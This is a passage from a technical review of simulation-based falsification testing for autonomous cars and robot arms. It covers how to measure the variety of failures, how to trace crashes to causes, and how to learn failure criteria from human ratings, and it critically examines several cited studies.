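Here m is the target distance between successes and failures during training. The penalty pulls a failure caused by a red table towards a failure caused by poor light, because both are failures. The resulting space is useful for predicting whether the robot will fail, but it is a poor basis for counting kinds of failure because training reduces the differences between them.

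To encourage variety, the agent's reward for a failure drops by five points for each consecutive repeat of the same change. An agent that alternates between two failing table colours avoids this penalty.

The abstract of the RoboMD paper reports that the method found up to 23 percent more "unique vulnerabilities" than vision-language models did, but the paper gives neither a rule for when two vulnerabilities are the same nor the counts behind the figure. The main experiment uses 500 pairs of runs, each with one success and one failure, and measures how often a method ranks the two correctly. RoboMD ranked 80.7 percent of pairs correctly on average over three tasks, and the best language model, GPT-4o with five worked examples, ranked 54.3 percent correctly. A method could rank all 500 pairs correctly even if every failure were of the same kind. The comparison also favours RoboMD because it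 had trained on labelled runs of the robot. A separate table gives counts of between one and six failure modes for each of nine controllers, but no counts from other search methods.

### Rewarding tests that differ from earlier ones

Once there is a distance, the search can include it in its objective. For a search that minimises c(x), the new objective is

c(x) − w × d(x)

where d(x) is the distance from the nearest failure already found and w sets the importance of variety. If w is too large, the search ranks a strange run that passes above an ordinary failure.

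It is cheaper to measure the distance between test scenes, because the search can do that before simulating anything. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, used this approach to test four vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In each simulated test, the robot had to pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge, from some position on a table. One of their methods trains a classifier on the results so far and gives each candidate scene the score

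α × (predicted failure probability) + (1 − α) × (distance to the nearest earlier scene)

The distance is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight α is the fraction of the test budget already used, capped at 0.85, so the search begins with unfamiliar scenes and gradually moves to likely failures.

Kanwal and colleagues compared their methods with random scenes and a classifier-free search for distant scenes. Each method ran 200 tests, and they repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the percentages of tests that failed and of regions of the table where at least one test failed.

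| Model | Failure rate: random | Distance only | Best with classifier | Regions with a failure: random | Distance only | Best with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 70.1 |

Seeking distant scenes barely increased the number of failures. The classifier greatly increased it for three of the models, but the variety of failures increased much less. For GR00T-N1.6, failures per 200 tests rose from about 71 to 131, an increase of over 80 percent, while the share of regions with a failure rose by only about 6 percent.

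Kanwal and colleagues call the second measure "trajectory coverage under failure", but it records where the object was. A robot that misses the carrot and one that drops it count as the same failure if the carrot was in the same place. The measure also favours their methods because finding more failures tends to fill more regions, even if the failures are all of one kind. The last column uses the best of several variants for each model, which makes the methods look even better. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of failures from each method. The study also reports how many of the seven objects were involved in at least one failure, but random testing already reached 95.7 percent or more, so there was little room to improve.

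### Several requirements at once

A tester can keep the scores for different requirements separate, so that a large violation of one doesn't hide the others. The search then needs a way to decide which of two runs is worse. One option is a rulebook, which is a set of rules partially ordered by importance. Avoiding collisions, for example, ranks above using turn signals correctly, but some pairs of rules can stay unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) defines each rule as a function that is zero when a run complies fully and grows with the degree of violation.

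*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) builds rulebooks into a falsifier. Run A counts as worse than run B if, for every rule that B breaks more badly, there is a more important rule that A breaks more badly. For example, a run in which the vehicle signals correctly but collides is worse than one in which it fails to signal but doesn't collide. If neither run is worse than the other, the search keeps both and continues to look near each.

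In the experiment, a car met five other vehicles at a four-way junction. The car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of them, measured between centres, and each vehicle counted as a separate requirement. The table shows the largest number of requirements that the search broke.

| How the search treated the requirements | One simulator | Five simulators in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by importance | 4 | 5 |
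| Separate but unranked | 3 | 4 |

Viswanadha and colleagues found no counterexamples when they merged the requirements into one objective and used an older search method. But the merged version was held to a stricter standard than this result suggests, because a run counted as a failure only if it broke all five requirements. A run that broke four would have counted as a pass, even though the ranked search never broke more than four in a run on one simulator.

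The experiment distinguishes failures by the vehicle involved. This suits the search, which is designed to collect as many violations as it can, but it doesn't measure how varied the failures are. A car that drives into a busy junction without slowing down could come too close to all five vehicles through a single mistake.

A complete ranking can reduce variety. If every rule has its own rank, one of any two different combinations of broken rules always counts as worse, so the search ends up keeping only the worst combination. Without a ranking, it can keep both a run that breaks rules 1 and 2 and a run that breaks only rule 3. A tester who wants different kinds of failure may prefer the unranked version, even though it broke fewer requirements in this experiment.

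Some tools turn the ranking back into numbers. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives each objective a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of objectives that rank below it. With five objectives in a strict order, the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the most important one outweighs breaking the other four together. However, the weights can also differ between objectives that the rulebook doesn't rank against each other. For example, an objective with three others below it has a weight of 8, while an unrelated one with none below it has a weight of 1.

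### Keeping the worst failure of each kind

Quality-diversity search divides the possible behaviours into cells and tries to find a bad failure for as many cells as possible. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robot arms with a method called Q-DEG. Each test environment is defined by 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and some of the colours. The robot attempts its task four times in each environment. Q-DEG tries to maximise the sum of the highest failure rates found in each cell, so another failure in the same cell raises the sum only if its environment has a higher failure rate than any found there before.

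The search also gives each new environment a reward, equal to its failure rate minus its cell's threshold. Each threshold starts at zero. After each test, it moves a tenth of the way towards the new failure rate if that rate is higher. If environments with a failure rate of 0.75 keep landing in the same cell, the first earns 0.75 and the eleventh only 0.26, so the search gradually turns to other cells.

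Q-DEG records the activity of a late layer of the robot's own neural network at the start of each attempt, reduces it to two numbers and uses them to place the attempt in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Zhao and colleagues describe this activity as the model's "first impression" of the scene. Because the cell depends on how the scene looks at the start, two attempts in which the robot drops the bowl in the same way can land in different cells, and an attempt in which it drops the bowl can share a cell with one in which it knocks over a plate. Counting filled cells would also favour Q-DEG over other methods, since it is designed to fill them.

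Q-DEG gives an environment a score of zero if all four attempts fail. This excludes tasks that may be impossible and ensures that each stored environment provides a successful attempt for later training. The rule also discards many serious failures. If the robot fails with probability p, the average score is p − p⁴. An environment where the robot fails 90 percent of the time scores about 0.24 on average, roughly the same as one where it fails 25 percent of the time. The rule suits Zhao and colleagues, who want to improve the robot, but a tester looking for the worst failures should remove it.

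They report that training three models on their own successes in these environments made them more robust than training on data from random environments or from environments found by searching only for high failure rates. This result is better evidence of useful variety than a count of cells, because it doesn't depend on how anyone draws the grid.

### Sampling from a distribution over failures

A tester can also draw failures at random from a distribution that favours likely and severe ones. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, sample disturbances x with a probability proportional to

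p(x) × e^J(x)

As before, the prior p(x) is the likelihood of a disturbance in real use. J(x) is a cost that rises as the outcome gets worse, whereas c(x) falls. Each extra unit of J offsets a drop in likelihood by a factor of e (about 2.7), and an extra 2.3 units offset a drop by a factor of ten.

The units of the cost therefore set the balance between likelihood and severity. In Dawson and Fan's electricity grid example, the cost function multiplies every violation of a limit by 100, so exceeding a limit by 0.1 adds 10 to the cost. This offsets a 22,000-fold drop in likelihood.

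This formula has no threshold that separates failures from passing runs. Dawson and colleagues added one, J*, in *RADIUM*, where the probability is proportional to

p(x) × e^(−[J* − J(x)]₊)

If the cost falls short of J*, the bracket equals the shortfall, and each unit of shortfall divides the weight by e. Above J*, the bracket is negative but never below −1, so even a very severe failure gets at most e times the weight of one exactly at the threshold. Among failed runs, the weight therefore depends mostly on likelihood rather than severity.

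Four invented situations show that the difference can be large. The last two columns give the share of samples from each situation, with J* set to 5.

| Situation | Prior probability | Cost J | Share without threshold | Share with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.8899 | 0 | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Near miss | 0.1 | 4 | 20.5% | 59.5% |
| Mild failure | 0.01 | 6 | 15.1% | 30.4% |
| Severe failure | 0.0001 | 12 | 61.0% | 0.4% |

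Without the threshold, the severe failure dominates even though it is 100 times rarer than the mild one. With the threshold, the severe failure almost disappears and most samples are near misses, because falling one unit short reduces a sample's weight only by a factor of e. Multiplying J and J* by 5 would sharpen the threshold and cut the near misses to about 2 percent. Testers should therefore check how many samples are actual failures before counting failure types.

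Both methods sample with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from a disturbance, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects it according to how much it raises or lowers the target probability. If two kinds of failure lie far apart, with only harmless runs between them, a chain can stay near one of them for a very long time. To reduce this problem, the program runs many chains at once. It can also begin by sampling from the prior and gradually strengthen the effect of the cost, which gives the chains time to spread out.

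Dawson and Fan tested the sampler on problems that included robot search teams, drone formations in wind and electricity grids. Each method produced a repaired design and a set of predicted failures for it. They then ran each design on 100,000 random disturbances and checked whether the predicted failures covered the worst costs. For the drones and the grids, the two baselines, training on random disturbances and gradient-based search, found no remaining failures in designs that still had them. Only the sampler predicted the worst-case costs accurately.

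This is a useful check against false reassurance, but it measures the range of costs, so a lost radio link and a drone blown off course would count as the same if they had the same cost. Each method was also tested against the failures of its own repaired design, so the result mixes the quality of the repair with the quality of the predictions. The random disturbances come from the same prior that the sampler uses, which suits a method that favours likely failures. They would also miss a one-in-a-million failure about 90 percent of the time, so a method that found one would usually get no credit for it.

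In *RADIUM*, Dawson and colleagues tested repaired controllers on 1,000 random disturbances, and their method generally had lower failure rates than comparable alternatives. This is indirect evidence that the sampler found varied failures, since a controller trained on one kind of failure would probably keep failing in other ways. But the test doesn't measure how many kinds the sampler found.

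## Tracing a failure to its cause

A cost function measures the outcome of a run, such as the smallest gap or the speed at impact, and different faults can produce the same outcome. Suppose a car hits a parked van at 8 metres per second. It may have failed to detect the van, or it may have detected the van and steered too close. If the car follows the same trajectory in both cases, any cost computed from it is the same, and so is a label such as "frontal collision". But the first fault is in the perception software and the second is in the planner, so repairing one does not repair the other.

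### One label, several faults

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted how often each kind of fault occurs in four end-to-end planners, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into a planned path. They ran the planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and checked whether the planner had detected the object it would hit in each plan that led to a collision.

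| Planner | Collisions | Object not detected | Object detected | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 376 | 40 (10.6%) | 320 (85.1%) | 16 (4.3%) |
| VAD | 463 | 96 (20.7%) | 328 (70.8%) | 39 (8.4%) |
| GenAD | 457 | 58 (12.7%) | 374 (81.8%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| SparseDrive | 445 | 58 (13.0%) | 358 (80.4%) | 29 (6.5%) |

The last column covers things like debris, which the nuScenes detection benchmark leaves out. A tester who blamed every collision on bad planning would misdiagnose about one in eight of SparseDrive's collisions and one in five of VAD's. The "detected" column combines collisions caused by a wrong forecast of where the object would go with those caused by a bad plan despite a good forecast.

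The table counts a plan as a collision if it comes within 1 metre of where a road user actually went in the next three seconds, although no car drove the plans. Consecutive plans overlap, so one dangerous situation can add several collisions to the table. UniAD's row also leaves out 1,369 of the 6,019 recorded moments because UniAD was tracking no vehicle, and these may well include some of its worst missed detections.

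The share of undetected objects also depends on what "detected" means. The released version of GenAD labels trucks, buses and trailers as cars. GenAD failed to detect the object in 12.7 percent of its collisions if those labels count as detections, and in 32.4 percent if detection requires the right class.

Even when a planner clearly fails to detect an object and then hits it, the missed detection may not have caused the collision. These planners hit hundreds of objects that they had detected, so they might have hit some of the missed ones anyway. To find the cause, the tester has to change one thing, run the scenario again and see whether the failure recurs.

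### Which obstacles caused the crash

Yaacov and colleagues run this experiment on the obstacles in a scene. They use the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of one particular event instead of general tendencies. Their method has to examine sets of obstacles because two obstacles can each be enough to cause a failure, in which case removing only one doesn't prevent it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example of this problem. Two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would have burned without the first arsonist, and also without the second, so checking whether the fire depended on each one separately would identify neither as a cause.

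For a simulated car that has crashed on an obstructed track, the method works as follows:

1. Each obstacle gets a variable, which is 1 if the obstacle stays where it was and 0 if the tester removes it. The track itself never changes.
2. The simulator runs the car again with only the obstacles marked 1.
3. An outcome variable, O, is 1 if the car fails in the same way as before, which here means crashing at the same obstacle. Otherwise O is 0.

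A **sufficient explanation** is a set of obstacles that reproduces the failure on an otherwise empty track, but no longer does if the tester leaves any of them out. A **necessary explanation** is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene changes O to 0, but only if the tester removes all of them. A scene can have several explanations of each type, and they can differ in size.

In the example that Yaacov and colleagues give, the car crashes into obstacle 6:

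| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation for the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. If only obstacle 3 is removed, the crash still happens because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, so they form a necessary explanation, although the two of them alone would not cause it.

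A tester can get more examples of a rare failure by keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and varying everything else, but needs the necessary explanation to find out what would have prevented the failure.

Knowing one type is not enough to work out the other. Obstacle 5 is in both of the sufficient sets above, so removing it would break both. But the scene might contain a third sufficient set without it, which only a simulation can determine. Removing an obstacle also changes the car's path, which may cause a failure somewhere else.

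The method therefore restricts explanations to obstacles that the car observed, but it still has to account for the others. An obstacle beyond the crash site played no part in the original crash, but the car may well hit it if the tester removes an earlier obstacle and the car gets further.

### Finding an explanation without trying every set

With 19 obstacles there are more than half a million possible sets to remove. Yaacov and colleagues therefore estimate how much each obstacle matters before they search. To find a necessary explanation, their algorithm

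1. removes random sets of obstacles, 50 times in the main experiment, and simulates each result;
2. keeps the sets whose removal changed the outcome, and discards any that contain a smaller one;
3. gives each obstacle a degree of responsibility, equal to 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set it belongs to;
4. removes the obstacles in order of responsibility, one more each time, until the outcome changes;
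5. looks for a smaller set among the obstacles it has removed.

In the example, obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of one half. Fifty samples may miss the pair and give a poor ranking, but this only lengthens the search. The algorithm always finds a necessary explanation as long as the car would not crash on an empty track.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, using a simple simulator called LiteRacer and a more detailed one called MetaDrive. They didn't let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car had hit, since that would prevent almost any crash without explaining it. On every type of track and with every number of obstacles, the algorithm needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search. With 19 obstacles, it averaged 746 simulations across the LiteRacer tracks, against 1,119 for the exhaustive search. The difference was much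 smaller in MetaDrive, where the algorithm needed 624 simulations and the exhaustive search 704. At 24 seconds per run, as in the drone simulation described earlier, explaining a single crash with 746 runs would take about five hours.

Sufficient explanations can be small. In an earlier experiment, Elimelech and colleagues analysed 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, and the median explanation contained only two or three of them. The number of runs needed to find an explanation depended heavily on the quality of the ranking. With 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs. The guided search took 399 when it used 200 samples for the ranking, but 1,261 when it used only 100. Skipping the final step reduced the guided search to about 109 runs, but the median explanation then contained 9.5 obstacles instead of 3.

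All of this treats an obstacle as either present or absent. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, also allow the tester to move obstacles, and define responsibility as

1 / (1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome. In one of their crashes, removing any one of five obstacles was enough, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. Under the new one, obstacle 8 scored 0.90 and obstacle 0 scored 0.36. These scores correspond to changes of about 0.1 and 1.8, so a slight shift of obstacle 8 would have prevented the crash. The three highest scores belonged to obstacles 7, 8 and 9, which together were the only sufficient explanation. The finer ranking also reduced the number of simulations in tests with 10 to 14 obstacles. However, the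 tester now has to choose a way of measuring distance, and has to decide, for example, whether a metre across the track is as large a change as a metre along it.

### Nearby scenes where the failure disappears

In falsification testing, a counterfactual is a scene similar to the failing one in which the failure doesn't occur. Engineers can compare the two runs to see where they diverge. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) describes DeCaF, a tool that learns a model of the system from passing and failing runs and uses it to look for a passing input close to the failing one.

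Yaacov and colleagues compared their own method with DeCaF and with a method that moved obstacles at random. Their method uses a third of its simulations to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. The table gives the average percentage of MetaDrive crashes for which each method found a counterfactual within 100 simulations.

| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random changes |
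|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87 | 59 | 74 |
| Straight | 74 | 27 | 38 |
| Mixed | 80 | 54 | 60 |

The counterfactuals were also closer to the original scene. On the straight track with 19 obstacles and 400 simulations, the average distance was 0.21 for necessary explanations, 0.39 for DeCaF and 0.42 for random changes. In LiteRacer, random changes succeeded every time, so success rates there can't show whether causal analysis helps.

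DeCaF was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its developers built it for Simulink models, where the inputs are signals that vary over time, but the inputs here were obstacle positions. The comparison also did not assess DeCaF's second output, a set of general conditions on the inputs under which the system should behave correctly.

A necessary explanation only has to change the type of failure, not prevent failure. If the car misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 7 instead, the algorithm accepts the removal even though the car still crashes. A tester who wants a safe run should require one explicitly.

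### Simplifying the scenario, or nudging it

Delta debugging, a technique programmers have long used, simplifies a failing input by deleting parts of it as long as the program still fails. *Towards Simplification of Failure Scenarios for Machine Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Shin and Pennada, 2024) explains why the technique is poorly suited to driving scenarios. It assumes that a failure is unambiguous, meaning that if two sets of elements each cause it, the elements they share also cause it. The obstacle example breaks this assumption, because obstacles 3, 5 and 6 cause the crash and so do 1, 5 and 6, but 5 and 6 alone do not. Delta debugging also requires running the program many times, and a detailed driving simulation can take minutes or hours.

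Shin and Pennada propose a search that removes as much of the scenario as possible, using a fast approximate model in place of most simulations. They had not yet built it, but they examined some failures by hand. In one, removing the buildings beside the road made no difference, while changing the weather from clear to rainy prevented the collision. This is a problem for any method based on removal, because a simplifier would normally treat clear weather as the neutral setting and leave it in place, even though here it helped cause the collision.

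Sensitivity analysis measures the effect of small changes to a failing run. Elimelech and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, who moved the obstacles in failing runs to see which parts of the environment were most strongly associated with the failure. This can show how fragile a failure is. A crash that disappears when an obstacle moves by a centimetre may deserve less attention than one that still happens after a shift of two metres. But changing one obstacle at a time can miss combinations. In the example, obstacles 1 and 3 might each appear unimportant because either can take the other's place.

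### From the scene to the software

Knowing that obstacles 1 and 3 were necessary for a crash narrows down where to look, but the defect that needs repair is somewhere in the software that responded to them.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) traces a failure to its cause in two stages. In its main example, a car driven by a system called LAV stops in the middle of a roundabout. The tool first changes only the scene, and finds that the car drives on normally if a red truck is removed. It then puts the truck back and changes the software's settings. Raising the speed limit has no effect, but the car drives on when the braking threshold is raised from 0.1 to 0.5. The truck resembled a red traffic light, so a neural network put the probability that the car should brake at around 0.2, which was high enough to trigger an emergency stop at the original threshold.

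Large driving systems, such as Apollo with its more than 1,100 settings, have too many settings to try them all. ROCAS therefore compares the messages that the software modules exchanged in the failing run with those from the run without the truck. It finds the first module whose messages differ and changes only that module's settings. Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types.

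A setting that prevents the accident isn't always the right repair. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would also ignore a real red light that the network rated at 0.3, and the network would still misclassify red trucks as traffic lights. ROCAS can only attribute an accident to something that has a setting, so it may report a fault in the network itself as a badly chosen threshold.

Another approach is to blame a whole module. Many driving systems have separate modules for perception, prediction of other road users' movements, planning and control. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, attribute a failure to a module if that module made an error during the run and no other module did. They applied this rule to failures that two existing testing tools had found in a system called Pylot:

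| Tool | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control | No single module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 |
| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 |

About half of the failures AVFuzzer found, and 72 percent of those BehAVExplor found, had no single cause. This is consistent with an earlier study of 221 bugs in robot software. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), that study found that failures often involve several components, even when the repair changes only one file.

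The rule also depends on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues found that prediction errors of 0.1 metres led to a system failure in about 1 percent of cases, and errors of 1 metre in 45 percent. With a strict threshold, the rule therefore attributes failures to modules whose errors were harmless. With a loose one, it misses errors that cause failures. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports perception errors that made a planner fail even though they appeared benign on common measures of perception quality.

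Replacing the suspected module with a perfect version is a more direct test. If the failure disappears, the original module was probably at fault. In a simulator, this is easy for perception, because the simulator stores every object's position. It is harder for planning, because the simulator has no record of the right path. A tester could substitute a planner that brakes immediately, but this would prevent many collisions, including some in which the original planner did nothing wrong.

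Replacing one module at a time can miss the cause of a crash when two modules are at fault. If perception and planning each have a fault that is enough to cause the crash, replacing only one of them won't prevent it, so neither appears to be the cause. Four modules have only 15 possible combinations, though, so it is practical to replace them in pairs and threes as well.

### What the answer depends on

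The elements the tester may change largely determine which causes the analysis can find. Elimelech and colleagues keep the shape of the track fixed, so every explanation assumes the track without listing it as a cause. If a car crashes because a bend is too tight for its speed, the analysis will attribute the crash to the obstacles on the bend and never to the bend. Their reason is that changing the track would arguably change the type of failure. Keeping the track fixed is reasonable for explaining one crash, but it could mislead an engineer who sees obstacles blamed in fifty crashes that all happened on tight bends.

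The analysis also needs a failure label before it can start, because the outcome variable must record whether each new run fails in the same way as the original. A pass/fail label is too coarse. Elimelech and colleagues show a case where removing the second obstacle makes the car crash into a different one. If both crashes were labeled only "fail", the remaining obstacles would appear to explain the original crash. Comparing whole trajectories is too fine, since almost any change to the scene alters the trajectory slightly and no run would count as the same failure. The tester has to choose failure types between these extremes, and a poor choice distorts the causes the analysis identifies.

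These methods also assume that the same scene always produces the same run. If the crash happens in only 80 percent of runs of the unchanged scene, about 10 of every 50 removals that have no real effect would appear to prevent it. Repeating each run several times would help, but it would multiply an already large number of runs.

### Searching again with a narrower criterion

Once testers know a cause, they can search for more failures that share it. Wang and colleagues do this for individual modules by trying to increase one module's errors while keeping the others' errors low. They count a failure only if that module alone caused it. Their search found 216.7 such failures in total across the four modules, while the best of three other tools found 79.0. The other tools were designed to find failures of any kind, so they were bound to do worse by this measure. Still, the result suggests that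 an ordinary search won't produce many failures caused by a particular module.

The same idea works with a temporal logic formula. Say the tester wants crashes caused by missed detections. For any one object, the requirement could be

G not (G[0,2] missed and F[2,3] hit)

where "missed" means that the object is in plain view but the car's software has not detected it, and "hit" means that the car collides with it. A run violates the requirement if the car misses an object for two seconds and hits it within the next second. As with the similar formula by Tuncali and colleagues, a violation only suggests that the missed detection caused the crash. The tester can check by running each counterexample again with perfect detection, and keep those in which the crash disappears. This adds one simulation per counterexample, which is affordable because the search itself uses only the formula.

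Testers can also use a known cause to exclude failures from a search. While engineers are repairing the perception software, a tester can ignore every crash that perfect detection would have prevented and look for other crashes. This helps when a search keeps returning the same failure.

Some methods look for causes across many runs instead of explaining one. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, uses test results to learn readable rules describing when a system fails, and reports that the rules stay fairly stable when the simulator gives inconsistent results. Such a rule might be that the car in the cut-in example crashes when the gap is below 17.3 metres. An engineer could easily turn this rule into a criterion for the next search, but it describes a pattern in the inputs, and the engineer would still have to find the slow reaction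 behind that pattern.

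## Learning failure criteria from people's judgements

A simple pass-or-fail rule can accept runs that most people would call dangerous. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated cars that pass because the only rule is that they must stay in their lane. One ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h, and the other goes through a red light.

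Birchler and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 to 5. People rated drives that passed the lane rule as safer than drives that failed it, so the rule captures part of what they care about. But when the car left its lane, they gave much lower ratings if there were obstacles, and the rule doesn't take obstacles into account.

An engineer could easily write another formula for red lights. Rarer situations are harder to cover, as Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E*, which presents Waymo's collection of unusual driving scenes. One scene contains a flock of birds, and a time-to-collision rule would need the birds' positions and paths, which are hard to measure. A rule against leaving the road would penalise a car for swerving partly off it to avoid an emergency. In such cases it may be easier to learn a criterion from people's judgements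 than to write one.

### What to ask people for

The choice of question determines what a search can do with the answers.

| What people supply | What the search gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each state, "dangerous" or "not dangerous" | A score at every step | The events that led up to that moment |
| A preference between two runs | A ranking of runs | A threshold, because one of two terrible runs still wins |
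| Ratings of possible paths in a scene | A distance from acceptable behaviour | Any judgement about other scenes |
| A label on a whole run | A verdict | The moment when the run went wrong |

Waymo has experts score three possible five-second paths in a scene from 0 to 10, and at least one path must score above 6. A driving system's Rater Feedback Score then depends on how closely its plan matches the rated paths. This allows for several acceptable responses, such as passing an obstacle on either side.

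The score is better suited to comparing systems than to falsification. A falsifier generates new scenes, for which nobody has rated any paths. Averaging can also hide the single terrible plan that a falsifier is meant to find. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) states that the reported score is a mean over eleven scene categories, and that two of the ten best published methods, SimWAM and FROST-Drive, scored 7.84 and 7.856 on the hidden test.

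### Guiding a search with labelled states

Du and Driggs-Campbell used labelled states to guide Adaptive Stress Testing in their highway test. They collected runs from random simulation and from a search with a simple hand-written score. The search produced more dangerous moments than random simulation did. People then labelled individual states as dangerous or not. Each state recorded what the tested car and the eight cars around it were doing, plus the positions and speeds of the five nearest cars.

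These labels trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random quantities instead of fixed numbers. Running it several times on the same state therefore gives several estimates of the probability of danger. Their mean is μ, and their variance σ² shows how much they disagree. The search receives this reward:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The tested car collides | 0 |
| Time runs out without a collision | −∞ |
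| Any other step | (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h(s) |

The hand-written heuristic h(s) depends on the distance to the nearest car ahead in the same lane, and β puts the classifier's output on a similar scale. The classifier determines nearly all of the reward when the estimates agree, and the heuristic gets more weight as they diverge.

Say that the tested car starts to change lanes although another car is right beside it. The car ahead is 40 metres away, so the heuristic gives only 2 out of 10. (Du and Driggs-Campbell describe h(s) as the distance itself, which would reward longer gaps if taken literally. This example uses a score that rises as the gap shrinks.) With β = 10 and five estimates from the network, the reward could come out in either of these ways:

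| Estimates | μ | σ² | From the classifier | From the heuristic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 8.96 | 0.01 | 8.97 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 5.16 | 0.28 | 5.44 |

In the first row, the classifier detects a danger that the heuristic misses. In the second, the classifier is clearly uncertain, yet the heuristic still gets only 14 percent of the weight. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the classifier always keeps at least three quarters of the weight. Replacing σ² with 4σ² would give the heuristic much more weight and lower the reward in the second row to 3.76.

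The step rewards also add up over a run. Thirty steps with μ at 0.5 give a higher total than ten steps with μ at 0.9, so the total reward favors runs that prolong moderate danger before the crash.

The experiment used a three-lane highway simulator with 40 vehicles. The system under test was a neural network trained to drive fast without colliding. Du and Driggs-Campbell compared their reward with two baselines:

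- The first used only the heuristic.
- The second called a state critical if the controller rated its best action far above the average of all its actions. This measure can mislead. A car following at a safe distance with traffic on both sides looks critical, because most other actions would cause a crash. A car that is about to crash whatever it does looks fine, because all its actions are equally bad.

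The second baseline produced only a slightly higher share of unsafe states under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety than the first. The human labels raised the share in both starting configurations tested, and in one the median rose from 21 to 32 percent. This is reasonably good evidence that the labels helped, because the heuristic and the measure both depend on following distance, which should have favored the heuristic. A crash after a long stretch of unsafe driving is also more likely to be the tested car's fault, though a high share doesn't prove fault.

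The experiment covered one driving policy in one simulator, on a straight road. Failure still meant a collision, so the labels influenced which crashes the search found but not which runs counted as failures. A run with many near misses but no collision got the lowest possible reward.

Two methods avoid the work of human labelling by learning from simulated outcomes. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) trains a hazard model on targets computed from simulator runs, using the relative position of other road users and how fast the tested car is closing in on them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) builds preference pairs by replaying altered scenes with an expert driving program in control. For both methods, someone again has to write down what counts as danger.

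### Learning the weights of a fixed formula

Comparisons between runs can adjust an existing temporal logic formula. In weighted STL, each part of the formula has a positive weight that multiplies its robustness. For "A and B", the score becomes

min(w₁ × ρ(A), w₂ × ρ(B))

Suppose a car must keep a minimum distance from pedestrians and stay below a speed limit. One run has margins of 3 for distance and 1 for speed, and another has 1.5 and 4. Each run's score is its smallest weighted margin, so with equal weights of 1 they score 1 and 1.5, and the second run ranks higher. If people prefer the first, a weight of 0.5 on distance changes the scores to 1 and 0.75 and reverses the order. The weights can also correct for differences in units, as the divisors did for AT6a.

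*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) searches for positive weights that correctly order as many of a person's comparisons as possible. The method's main attraction is that positive weights can't change the sign of the score. If the car breaks the speed limit, the run's score stays negative however generously the car treats pedestrians. Trying 1,000 random sets of weights worked about as well as a gradient-based search and was much faster.

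In the study, eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the traffic rule. For each situation, the method learned a person's weights from 35 pairs and predicted their choices on the other 15.

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
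| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

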